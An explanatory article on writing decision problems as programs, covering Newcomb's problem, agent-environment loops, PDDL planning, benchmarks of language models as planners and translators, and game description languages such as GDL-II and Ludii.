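# Writing environments as programs to test how agents make decisions

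## What a decision problem written as a program contains

A decision problem is a situation in which an agent has to choose between actions and the outcome depends at least partly on the choice. Philosophers usually state such problems as stories, and economists as tables of payoffs. To test how a particular agent makes decisions, such as a robot controller, a chess engine or a language model, researchers write the problem as a program. This program, called an *environment*, presents the situation, responds to the agent and produces a score. Programmers can write an environment as a description in a planning language, as the rules of a game, as code that accepts one action at a time, or as a small world with the agent inside it. Which mistakes a test can reveal depends a good deal on the form they choose.

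Most environments share a loop in which the agent receives an *observation* and picks an *action*. The environment then returns the next observation and a *reward*, a number that counts towards the score.

```
observation = environment.reset()
history = [observation]
score = 0
repeat until the episode ends:
    action = agent.act(history)
    observation, reward = environment.step(action)
    history = history + [action, reward, observation]
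    score = score + reward
```

An *episode* is one run from `reset` to the end. The *history* is the sequence of observations, rewards and actions so far. The *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action given the history (or the state of the environment). Always pressing the left button is a policy, and so is tossing a coin to decide which button to press.

The names `reset` and `step` come from Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) standardised the environment but deliberately left the agent unspecified, so that people could build agents however they liked. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes Gym's maintained successor, in which only `step` moves the simulation forward, and its only input is an action.

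In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues write the same loop as two functions, π for the agent and μ for the environment. If each *x* is a reward paired with an observation and each *y* is an action, then *yₙ* = π(*x₁y₁…xₙ*) and *xₙ₊₁* = μ(*x₁y₁…xₙyₙ*). Each function takes the history so far and returns the next item.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

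The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known test case in 1960. An agent faces a clear box, which holds 5, and a closed box. It may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has put 10 in the closed box if it predicted one-boxing, and has otherwise left it empty. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, uses these small payoffs in place of the traditional thousand and million dollars. One-boxing yields 10 if the closed box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing yields 15 or 5. Taking both boxes therefore yields 5 more whatever the closed box holds, but an agent that the predictor expects to take both will find the closed box empty.

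```
prediction = predict(agent)
closed = 10 if prediction is "one box", otherwise 0
action = agent.act("a clear box with 5 in it, and a closed box")
score = closed if action is "one box", otherwise closed + 5
```

Three of these four lines are trivial. All the difficulty sits in `predict(agent)`, and the story says very little about it.

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) find that the usual description of Newcomb's problem is loose enough to fit two different games. In one, the predictor fixes how its prediction depends on the choice, and the player sets the probabilities of the choice, so the player should take only the opaque box. In the other, the predictor fixes the probability of each prediction outright, and the player chooses independently of it, so the player should take both boxes. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two sets of assumptions conflict,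 so nobody can be playing both games at once. A prose description can leave open whether the prediction depends on the agent, but a program can't, because the line that computes `prediction` either uses something about the agent or does not.

If the line uses nothing about the agent and the closed box is full with a fixed probability *q*, one-boxing earns 10*q* on average and two-boxing earns 10*q* + 5. If instead the prediction is right with probability α whichever way the agent goes, one-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10(1 − α), so one-boxing earns more once α exceeds 0.75. Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's accuracy a red herring. It is irrelevant to which game the story describes, but once the prediction depends on the choice, it determines which choice earns more on average.

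In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) observed that the prediction may come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. A programmer could move the `predict` line below the `act` line without changing any score, provided that `predict` never receives the variable `action` and that acting doesn't change the agent.

Lewis would take both boxes no matter how reliable the predictor is. He grants that people who decline the small prize will probably get the large one, but denies that this makes declining rational, since the closed box is full or empty regardless of what one does now. Running the program would not change his mind, because it shows which policy collects the most, and the two camps can agree on that.

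In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its exact copy sit in separate rooms. Each may take 5 or leave it, and each also receives 10 if the other leaves the 5. Taking the 5 pays 5 more whatever the other does, but if both copies make the same choice, they get 10 each by leaving it and only 5 each by taking it. Lewis, who credits the version with twins to Robert Nozick, argued that this is a form of Newcomb's problem, because the best way to predict an agent is to put a replica of it in the same predicament and see what it does, and the other prisoner is such a replica. In code, the `predict(agent)` call from Newcomb's problem becomes `copy.act(...)`.

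### What the code has to settle

Newcomb's problem has two clear options, but a program also has to handle a reply that is neither of them. Written descriptions of decision problems seldom mention this case, though language models often give such replies. In *ChessArena* (2025), a chess competition between models, 31.1% of the decisive games ended because a model could not give a legal move, and only 25.2% ended in checkmate.

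Designers handle illegal moves quite differently. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) presents XiangqiBench, a set of Chinese-chess endgames in which the model loses after more than three illegal moves in a row. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) allows ten in a single turn, and almost no model loses that way. MOSAIC's *Chess LLM Worker* describes software that sends the model corrective feedback and plays a random legal move for it once the retries run out.

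Substituting a random move when a model fails to name a legal one can bias the results. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a benchmark built on a new strategy game, small language models that could pick only from the legal moves lost most of their games to an opponent that played at random. One of them won 5, lost 37 and drew 8. If chess is similar to that game, a weak model might do better with a random substitute than with a legal move it chose itself.

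A model's tendency to repeat a failed move depends partly on how the *test harness* words the rejection. The harness is the code around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and records the score. It normally writes the failed move into the transcript and asks again. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the effect of this record on eight small models in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. On average, the record made the failed move more likely, by a factor of about four for each token (word fragment) of the move. The effect held for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost, and one model showed the reverse. Describing the failure without including the move removed most of the effect on average.

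The program also determines what each agent knows. Chai and colleagues tested twelve models under two regimes. In one, the model received an updated board and a list of legal moves after every turn, and could try out sequences of moves on a spare board. In the other, it saw the board once and then had to keep track of the position from the moves. The average win rate fell from 4.15% in the first regime to 1.82% in the second. The two regimes also used different instructions, so the missing board may not explain the drop. When the researchers held the instructions fixed and retested the two strongest models on positions they had solved before, removing the board updates and extra commands had a smaller effect. GPT-5.5's win rate fell from 39.7% to 38.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 48.3% to 41.7%. Under the full restricted regime, they won 9.5% and 20.0% of trials, respectively.

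Finally, a program must define what is scored. XiangqiBench scores only the final result. Scoring the first move instead, as a chess puzzle does, would have given those two models roughly two to five times as many successes, because most games that began with the right move still ended without a win. The stopping rule can also change which behaviour scores best. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that would crash just past the finishing line. If the race really ends at the line, the crash doesn't affect the score. But if the line is only where the experimenter ran out of time, the car should drive as though the race continued.

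### Five kinds of access to the agent

What can `predict(agent)` work with? A programmer can give an environment five different things.

| What the environment has | How it can fill the closed box | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | Wait for the choice, then fill the box to match it with some fixed accuracy | Ordinary environment |
| The probabilities of its actions | Draw a prediction with those probabilities | Policy-dependent environment |
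| A copy of the agent that can run | Show the copy the same boxes and record what it takes | Extended environment |
| The agent's source code | Analyse the code, for instance by searching for a proof that it one-boxes | Open-source game, if all the players are programs that can read one another |
| The agent as part of the world's own state | Let some other part of the world work from whatever traces of the agent reach it | World with an embedded agent |

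Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem becomes a regular decision process if the predictor foresees only the action itself, with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns a reward of 10 and two-boxing earns 5. A learner with no notion of being predicted can learn which is better by trying both, so much of the puzzle disappears.

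In their own version, which uses the probabilities, an agent that one-boxes with probability *p* finds the closed box full with probability *p*, whichever action it then draws. It collects 10*p* on average from the closed box and 5(1 − *p*) from the clear one. The total is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements such an environment. The agent passes it both the policy and the action drawn from that policy, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). This equals *p* when α is 1 and is always 0.5 when α is 0.5. With 1 in the clear box instead of 5, one-boxing becomes the best policy once α exceeds 0.55.

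In a problem with a single decision, a runnable copy of the agent adds little to this. An environment can estimate the probabilities by running the copy many times, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) treats any part of the environment that follows the agent's policy as in effect a copy of the agent. A runnable copy becomes useful when there are many possible situations, because the environment can start it from a history that never took place.

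An agent's source code can be analyzed as well as run. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) had programs play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. They used provability logic to construct some that cooperate with programs unlike themselves but never with one that defects. When the agent is instead part of the world's state, the programmer doesn't pass its code to other programs. The agent's memory and code are stored with everything else, and any process that can reach them can read or alter them.

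### When an environment separates two agents

An environment *separates* two agents if they receive different expected scores in it. A class of environments can reveal a failure only if at least one of them separates an agent that has the failure from one that lacks it, so we can compare ways of writing tests by which failures they can reveal.

Suppose two agents each have a left button and a right button, and both press left every time. If the history showed that it had just pressed right, the first agent would go back to pressing left, while the second would press right again. Because neither ever presses right, they produce the same history and earn the same score in any ordinary environment, however long the test runs and however it is designed. Alexander and colleagues, who prove the general result with essentially this pair, separate them with an extended environment. It runs a copy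 of the agent on the history that never happens and gives a reward of 1 if the copy presses left and 0 if it does not, so the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

Whether pressing right twice deserves the name of failure is another matter. If it does, no ordinary environment will ever expose it.

The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. Two models may get different scores at chess because one plays better or because one formats its moves better. Estimating an expected score also takes repeated attempts. On XiangqiBench, the best model won at least one of three attempts on 46 of the 119 positions, but won all three on only 7.

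### Self-prediction and embeddedness

*Self-prediction* is an agent's ability to work out what it would do in a given situation. An environment by Alexander and colleagues tests this almost directly. The agent sees statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1", and earns its reward by correctly judging whether they are true. The environment checks the answer on a copy of the agent, so the check doesn't change the agent under test.

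An agent is *embedded* when it is part of the world it acts on and can be changed by that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, and nothing in the game can affect him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no clean input and output channels, she is smaller than her world and so cannot hold a full model of it, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Each of these features creates problems that Alexei does not face.

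An agent can have trouble with counterfactuals but not with embeddedness, or the reverse. Alexei might be very bad at judging statements about what he would do, even though he is outside his game. A cleaning robot that shorts its own circuits with a wet mop has failed as an embedded agent, even if it predicted its every movement correctly. Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma involve both counterfactuals and embeddedness. Demski and Garrabrant trace them to embeddedness, because a world larger than the agent has room for copies of it. But a programmer can pose either problem with a single call to `copy.act` and leave the agent itself outside the environment, which then cannot alter the agent's code.

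## Planning languages

In the loop of `reset` and `step`, an agent makes one choice, sees what happens and then makes the next. With a planning language, the programmer instead writes down which facts hold at the start, how each action changes them and which facts should hold at the end. A program called a *planner* reads this description and chooses every action before the first one takes effect. It returns a *plan*, a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

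The standard planning language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee wrote it for a 1998 competition so that researchers could compare planners on the same problems. The manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), restricts the language to the "physics" of a domain, meaning which facts and actions are possible and what the actions do. The committee deliberately left out advice on how to reach a goal, although most planners need some.

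### A complete example

In Blocksworld, a standard test domain, a hand moves blocks one at a time. The *domain file* lists the actions and the predicates, which are the kinds of fact that can hold.

```
(define (domain blocksworld)
  (:requirements :strips)
  (:predicates (on ?x ?y) (on-table ?x) (clear ?x)
               (holding ?x) (hand-empty))
  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?x)
    :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (hand-empty))
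    :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
                 (not (on-table ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
  (:action put-down
    :parameters (?x)
    :precondition (holding ?x)
    :effect (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x) (hand-empty)
                 (not (holding ?x))))
  (:action unstack
    :parameters (?x ?y)
    :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
    :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y) (not (on ?x ?y))
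                 (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
  (:action stack
    :parameters (?x ?y)
    :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
    :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty)
                 (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y)))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark stand for any object. An action's *precondition* must hold before the action can happen. Its *effect* lists the facts that the action makes true and, marked with `not`, the facts that it makes false. A separate *problem file* gives the objects, the initial state and the goal.

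```
(define (problem swap)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects blue orange)
  (:init (on blue orange) (on-table orange) (clear blue) (hand-empty))
  (:goal (on orange blue)))
```

The blue block starts on top of the orange one, and the planner has to reverse them, which it can do in four actions. It can't begin with `(pick-up orange)`, because `(clear orange)` does not hold yet.

| Action | Facts that hold afterwards |
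|---|---|
| (start) | `(on blue orange)` `(on-table orange)` `(clear blue)` `(hand-empty)` |
| `(unstack blue orange)` | `(holding blue)` `(on-table orange)` `(clear orange)` |
| `(put-down blue)` | `(on-table blue)` `(on-table orange)` `(clear blue)` `(clear orange)` `(hand-empty)` |
| `(pick-up orange)` | `(holding orange)` `(on-table blue)` `(clear blue)` |
| `(stack orange blue)` | `(on orange blue)` `(on-table blue)` `(clear orange)` `(hand-empty)` |

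The guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* points out that predicates have no inherent meaning. The meaning of `holding` depends entirely on the actions that require or change it and on where it appears in the initial state. If a programmer replaced `holding` with `xqz` throughout the domain and problem files, a conventional planner would face the same problem.

### States and transitions

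Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, give the usual mathematical definition. A state *s* is the set of facts that hold. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts it adds, add(*a*), and a set it deletes, del(*a*). If *s* contains all of pre(*a*), the action leads to the state

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

In the first step above, `unstack` deletes `(on blue orange)`, `(clear blue)` and `(hand-empty)`, and adds `(holding blue)` and `(clear orange)`. It does not add or delete `(on-table orange)`, so that fact still holds. A plan solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold just before it runs and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

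The definition assumes a single agent, since only the planner's own actions change the state. Outcomes are certain, because γ returns exactly one state. The planner also has full knowledge, because it can read the whole initial state in the problem file. Any fact that the initial state leaves out is false, whereas a fact that the goal leaves out may be true or false when the plan ends.

Newcomb's problem does not fit these assumptions well. A later version of the language, *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003), has numbers, so a programmer can write the payoffs. But the contents of the closed box have to go into the initial state, where the planner can read them. Whether the number there is 10 or 0, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking only the closed one. A programmer who knew the planner well could guess its choice and fill in the number to match, but then the programmer would be making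 the prediction, not the environment.

### Chance, hidden facts and beliefs

Younes and Littman (2004), in *PPDDL1.0*, added probabilistic effects and rewards to PDDL. Their problems are Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. Since an action may now turn out in several ways, a fixed list of actions can fail halfway, and a full solution is a policy. A predictor that is right 90% of the time takes two short actions (leaving out the preconditions that stop the agent from choosing twice):

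```
(:action take-closed-box
  :effect (probabilistic 0.9 (increase (reward) 10)))
(:action take-both-boxes
  :effect (and (increase (reward) 5)
               (probabilistic 0.1 (increase (reward) 10))))
```

In the version of Newcomb's problem that uses only the agent's action, taking only the closed box earns 9 on average and taking both boxes earns 6. The code represents the prediction only as two probabilities. If the programmer put the contents of the closed box into the state instead, the agent would see them, because the 2004 planning competition assumed full observability, as Younes and Littman's *IPC 2004 Probabilistic Planning Track* specifies.

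According to *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025), the planning competition introduced RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, in 2011 for problems with uncertainty, and the language can describe processes that the agent only partly observes. The programmer writes a probability distribution for each state variable and specifies separately what the agent observes. For example, a box can hold 10 while the agent sees only its closed lid.

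In *epistemic planning*, the state also includes what agents know and believe. For example, looking into a box changes what the agent knows but not the box. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) explains such problems first for one agent and then for several, and *E-PDDL* (2021) proposes a standard notation for them. (Game description languages also extend planning languages to several players, but do so by giving each player separate moves and goals.) An epistemic planner could reason about a predictor who believes that the agent will take one box. But the programmer writes that belief into the file, so it stays the same whichever planner reads the file.

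### Checking a plan

Researchers score a planner by passing its plan to a *validator*. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the validator that checked several thousand plans in the third International Planning Competition. Fox and Long note that a validator for the basic language only has to simulate the plan.

```
validate(domain, problem, plan):
    state = problem.init
    for action in plan:
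        if some precondition of action is not in state: return "invalid"
        state = (state − del(action)) ∪ add(action)
    if state contains problem.goal: return "valid"
    otherwise: return "invalid"
```

`validate` does not take the planner as an input, and the state does not include it. Two planners that output the same plan therefore get the same verdict, even if one searched through thousands of states and the other had memorised the answer. The two agents that always press the left button would also get the same verdict, since both would submit "left, left, left". An organiser can time the planners, but the time they take is not part of the problem that PDDL describes.

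*PDDLGym* (Silver and Chitnis, 2020) turns the same files into Gym environments, so that an agent can choose one action at a time and respond to what happens. The environment still receives only actions from the agent.

A tester can learn more by giving one planner several versions of a problem and comparing the plans. Most of what researchers have learned about language models from PDDL comes from such comparisons.

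### Language models as planners

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) used templates to translate PDDL problems into English, gave them to language models, and translated the models' plans back for a validator to check. GPT-4 found a valid plan for 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems (34.3%). In one example, it cleared a block it didn't need to move and took six steps where four would do, but the plan still passed because a valid plan need not be short. When asked what state a given sequence of actions would lead to, GPT-4 was right 31.8% of the time. Much of its difficulty with planning may therefore have come from failing to keep track of the blocks.

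PlanBench also includes "Mystery" versions of its problems, which replace the names of actions, predicates and objects with misleading words or random strings. This doesn't affect a conventional planner, so any drop in a model's score comes from its reliance on the names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best conventional language model tested solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but none reached 5% on the Mystery ones. Even with a key for translating the names back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason step by step, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings.

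The same study tested whether o1-preview could recognise impossible goals, such as two blocks each on top of the other. It identified 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54%. On problems with solutions of at least 20 steps, its success rate fell to 23.6%.

Newer models do far better on much harder tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains. Its Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans run to over 1,000 steps. The models received the PDDL files directly and could not use tools. VAL checked their plans. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planner in the comparison, had 30 minutes per problem.

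| Planner or model | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

So the earlier finding that language models cannot plan no longer holds, at least where any valid plan will do. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues judge that conventional planners are still decisively better at it. Conventional planners also need much less computation. The models' performance varies by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain with repetitive plans but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

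Random names do not disguise a problem completely. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training data. But recall can't explain most of its success. Random names lowered its total by only seven in the four domains it never identified (from 141 to 134), the same drop as in the four it often identified (from 104 to 97).

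### Translating prose into PDDL

A conventional planner needs someone to write the PDDL first. Language models can do this too, and researchers have tested how well they capture the problem that the prose describes. (Giving the model the prose and asking it for a decision is a different test.)

In Planetarium, Zuo and colleagues gave models a domain file and an English description of a problem, and asked them to write the problem file. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the intended problem. A check that only ran a planner and a validator would have passed nearly all the files.

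Comparing two problem files takes care because goals that are written differently can be equivalent. In the two-block example above, orange can only be on blue if blue is on the table and the hand is empty, so adding those two facts to the goal changes nothing. Zuo and colleagues' program first adds to each goal every fact it implies. It then searches for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two problems identical.

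Some of GPT-4o's errors had causes other than misunderstanding the prose. Models kept adding type labels to objects in domains that have no types, perhaps because many published versions of those domains do have them. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored the labels.

*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the harder task of writing the domain file. The model gets a general description of each predicate and action and has to work out the preconditions and effects. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a valid file 72.3% of the time. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the reference file, it scored 57.6 for preconditions and 58.8 for effects. Invalid files seem to count as zero, so the scores among valid files would be nearer 80. The model was also tested with three chances to correct errors reported by the parser, which can detect a missing bracket but not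 a missing precondition. The share of valid files rose to 89.1%, but the score for preconditions rose only to 65.0.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. Researchers are also building agents for the task, as in *PDDLCoder* (2026).

Hu and colleagues checked the errors by hand and found that most were missing preconditions or effects. One such omission can invalidate a whole test. If the `stack` action above lacked `(not (clear ?y))`, a block would stay clear with another on top of it, and a planner could stack two blocks directly on the same one. The validator would accept that plan because it uses the same faulty file. Asking a language model to look for such mistakes did not help much either. Hu and colleagues had a model and human annotators judge the same generated domains, and the model's agreement with the annotators was only slightly better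 than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

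## Game description languages

Game description languages extend planning languages to several players. The best known is the Game Description Language (GDL), which researchers at Stanford wrote for a competition that began in 2005. The entrants were *general game players*, programs that receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without human help. A chess engine would not qualify, because its programmers analysed chess in advance.

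### Eight keywords

A GDL rule has the form `head :- conditions`, which means the head is true if all the conditions are. Capital letters stand for variables. The programmer invents most of the names, but eight have a fixed meaning.

| Keyword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `role(R)` | R is a player |
| `init(F)` | F is a fact at the start |
| `true(F)` | F is a fact now |
| `legal(R, M)` | R may make move M now |
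| `does(R, M)` | R makes move M in this step |
| `next(F)` | F will be a fact after this step |
| `terminal` | The game is over |
| `goal(R, V)` | R's score is V |

In tic-tac-toe, for example, this rule lets a player mark any blank cell when it is that player's turn:

```
legal(R, mark(X, Y)) :- true(turn(R)), true(cell(X, Y, blank)).
```

As in PDDL, a state in GDL is a set of facts. To find the legal moves, a program adds a `true` statement for each current fact and derives every `legal` statement it can. It then adds a `does` statement for each player's move and derives the `next` statements, which make up the new state. Any fact that no `next` rule produces disappears, whereas in PDDL a fact lasts until an action deletes it. GDL descriptions therefore need extra rules to preserve facts that don't change, such as one that keeps a marked cell marked.

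All the players move at every step. In a game with turns, a waiting player has a single legal move that does nothing.

GDL can also describe environments that aren't games in the everyday sense. *Specifying Multiagent Environments in the Game Description Language*, by Schiffel and Thielscher, uses it for a small grid on which two guards try to catch a third agent before it escapes through an exit. The paper shows that GDL can describe any discrete environment in which the agents act simultaneously and every outcome is certain.

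### Running a match

A program called the *game master* runs each match.

```
send each player its role, the rules and the time limits
state = the facts derived from init
repeat until terminal holds in state:
    moves = one move from each player
    replace any missing or illegal move with a random legal one
    state = the facts derived from next, given state and moves
    send all the moves to every player
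give each player the score derived from goal
```

The players see the rules, but the game master sees only the players' moves. A GDL game is therefore an ordinary environment.

### Hidden information and chance

Because GDL players learn every move, they can always work out the full state. This rules out poker and backgammon. An extension called GDL-II adds two keywords. `random` is a player that chooses among its legal moves with equal probability, and `sees(R, P)` means that player R perceives P. The game master no longer announces the moves, so each player learns only its own last move and what the `sees` rules specify.

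*Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information* (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2014) illustrates GDL-II with the Monty Hall game. A car is behind one of three doors. A guest picks a door, the host opens another door with no car behind it, and the guest may then switch to the remaining door. The rules below follow the paper's, with shorter names.

```
role(guest).  role(random).
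init(shut(1)).  init(shut(2)).  init(shut(3)).  init(turn(1)).

legal(random, hide(D)) :- true(turn(1)), true(shut(D)).
legal(guest, pick(D))  :- true(turn(1)), true(shut(D)).
legal(random, open(D)) :- true(turn(2)), true(shut(D)),
                          not true(picked(D)), not true(car(D)).
legal(guest, wait)     :- true(turn(2)).
legal(guest, stay)     :- true(turn(3)).
legal(guest, switch)   :- true(turn(3)).
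legal(random, wait)    :- true(turn(3)).

sees(guest, D) :- does(random, open(D)).

next(car(D))    :- does(random, hide(D)).
next(car(D))    :- true(car(D)).
next(shut(D))   :- true(shut(D)), not does(random, open(D)).
next(picked(D)) :- does(guest, pick(D)).
next(picked(D)) :- true(picked(D)), not does(guest, switch).
next(picked(D)) :- does(guest, switch), true(shut(D)),
                   not true(picked(D)).
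next(turn(2))   :- true(turn(1)).
next(turn(3))   :- true(turn(2)).
next(turn(4))   :- true(turn(3)).

terminal         :- true(turn(4)).
goal(guest, 100) :- true(picked(D)), true(car(D)).
goal(guest, 0)   :- true(picked(D)), not true(car(D)).
goal(random, 0).
```

Suppose that `random`, which plays the host, hides the car behind door 1 while the guest picks door 3.

| Moves | The guest sees | Facts afterwards |
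|---|---|---|
| `hide(1)`, `pick(3)` | nothing | `car(1)` `picked(3)` `shut(1)` `shut(2)` `shut(3)` `turn(2)` |
| `open(2)`, `wait` | 2 | `car(1)` `picked(3)` `shut(1)` `shut(3)` `turn(3)` |
| `wait`, `switch` | nothing | `car(1)` `picked(1)` `shut(1)` `shut(3)` `turn(4)` |

In the second step, `open(2)` is the host's only legal move, because door 1 hides the car and the guest has picked door 3. In the third step, the guest switches to door 1, the only other closed door. The game ends and the guest scores 100.

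When choosing whether to switch, the guest cannot tell this play from one in which the car is behind door 3 and the host opened door 2. The two points belong to the same *information set*, a set of points in a game that the player to move cannot tell apart. Once the guest has picked door 3, the first play has probability 1/3 and the second has probability 1/6, because in the second the host could also have opened door 1. Switching therefore wins two times in three. The rules do not state these probabilities, but a player can work them out from the moves available to `random`.

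In GDL-II, each player has to remember what it has seen and draw conclusions from it. GDL-III extends GDL-II by letting the rules refer to players' knowledge, so a game could end, for example, as soon as the guest knows where the car is.

### Games as trees

Game theorists often describe a game as a tree, known as its *extensive form*. Each node is a point in the game and each branch is a possible move. The description also specifies who moves at each node, the probabilities of chance moves, the payoffs at the end of each path and the information sets.

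Thielscher proved in *The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal* (2011) that GDL-II can describe every finite extensive-form game. His definition of a game places conditions on the information sets that exclude some games with forgetful players.

Thielscher builds a tree from a GDL-II game that always ends. Each node is the sequence of states and moves so far. He puts simultaneous moves in a fixed order and hides the earlier ones from the players who move later. Two nodes belong to the same information set for a player if that player has made the same moves and perceived the same things on the way to both.

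The sequence is needed because a state can lack information that a player has. In one of Schiffel and Thielscher's examples, a spy sees which of three coloured wires arms a bomb and signals a colour to a second spy, who must cut the right wire. The second spy perceives the signal, but the state doesn't record it. If the information sets depended only on the state, the second spy could only guess.

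Thielscher turns a tree into GDL-II rules by representing each node as a single fact and each branch as a legal move. If a chance outcome has probability 1/3, he gives `random` three equally likely moves, one of which leads to that outcome. This works for any rational probability. Each player learns only the number of the current information set, through a `sees` rule. The length of the rules is roughly proportional to the size of the tree, so the method is impractical for chess, but it is enough to prove the theorem.

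In *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022) proved the same for Ludii, a system with over 1,000 games, mostly board games. Ludii's language has no simple way to list the nodes of a tree, so they draw the tree as a game board. A hidden marker moves along the branches to record the true position. Each player also has a separate copy of the board, with markers on every position that player cannot rule out.

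### Readability and speed

Languages that can describe the same games may differ greatly in how easy they are to read. GDL has no built-in notion of a board or a line, so a description of tic-tac-toe has to define rows, columns and diagonals. Ludii has keywords for such concepts, so the rule for winning is just `(end (if (is Line 3) (result Mover win)))`. This makes Ludii a much larger language than GDL, with a few thousand keywords.

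In *Regular Games*, Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues (2025) use two languages. Designers write rules in the higher-level one, which resembles an ordinary programming language. A compiler translates these rules into a minimal language, in which a game is a network of nodes and a move is a path through it, and then into C++. Miernik and colleagues prove that the minimal language, too, can describe every finite turn-based game with hidden information and chance, as long as the probabilities are ratios of whole numbers.

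Speed matters because many game-playing programs simulate thousands of games before each move. GDL is slow because a program has to make logical deductions at every step. Ludii is faster than the fastest GDL systems, and Regular Games is typically 10 to 20 times faster than Ludii, although the gap varies considerably. The table shows how many complete games with random moves each system can simulate per second.

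| Game | Regular Games | Ludii |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1,297,176 | 55,858 |
| Breakthrough | 82,135 | 3,365 |
| Reversi | 28,445 | 1,497 |
| Gomoku | 26,126 | 19,603 |

### Newcomb's problem as a game

The universality theorems might suggest that any of these languages can express Newcomb's problem. There are two natural ways to try. One is to make the predictor a player that moves first:

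```
legal(predictor, fill)        :- true(turn(1)).
legal(predictor, leave_empty) :- true(turn(1)).
next(full)                    :- does(predictor, fill).
next(full)                    :- true(full).
legal(agent, one_box)         :- true(turn(2)).
legal(agent, two_box)         :- true(turn(2)).
```

(The rules for waiting, turns and scores are omitted.) Without a `sees` rule, the agent does not know whether the closed box is full. If `random` plays the predictor, it fills the box with a fixed probability, so two-boxing earns 5 more on average. The predictor could instead be a player that scores points for a correct prediction. Two-boxing would still earn the agent 5 more whatever the predictor did, so a predictor that expected the agent to maximise its score would leave the box empty.

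The organiser of a match could give the predictor's role to a program that had studied the agent, and one-boxers might well earn more as a result. But the link between the prediction and the agent's move would then come from the choice of opponent, and the rules would not change. A GDL rule can't create this link, because the `does` relation refers only to moves that players actually make, and the syntax does not allow `legal` to depend on `does`. The predictor's options therefore cannot depend on what the agent is about to do.

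The other way is to fill the box after the agent chooses:

```
legal(agent, one_box) :- true(turn(1)).
legal(agent, two_box) :- true(turn(1)).
next(full)            :- does(agent, one_box).
```

One-boxing now earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5, so the puzzle has become an ordinary choice between two amounts.

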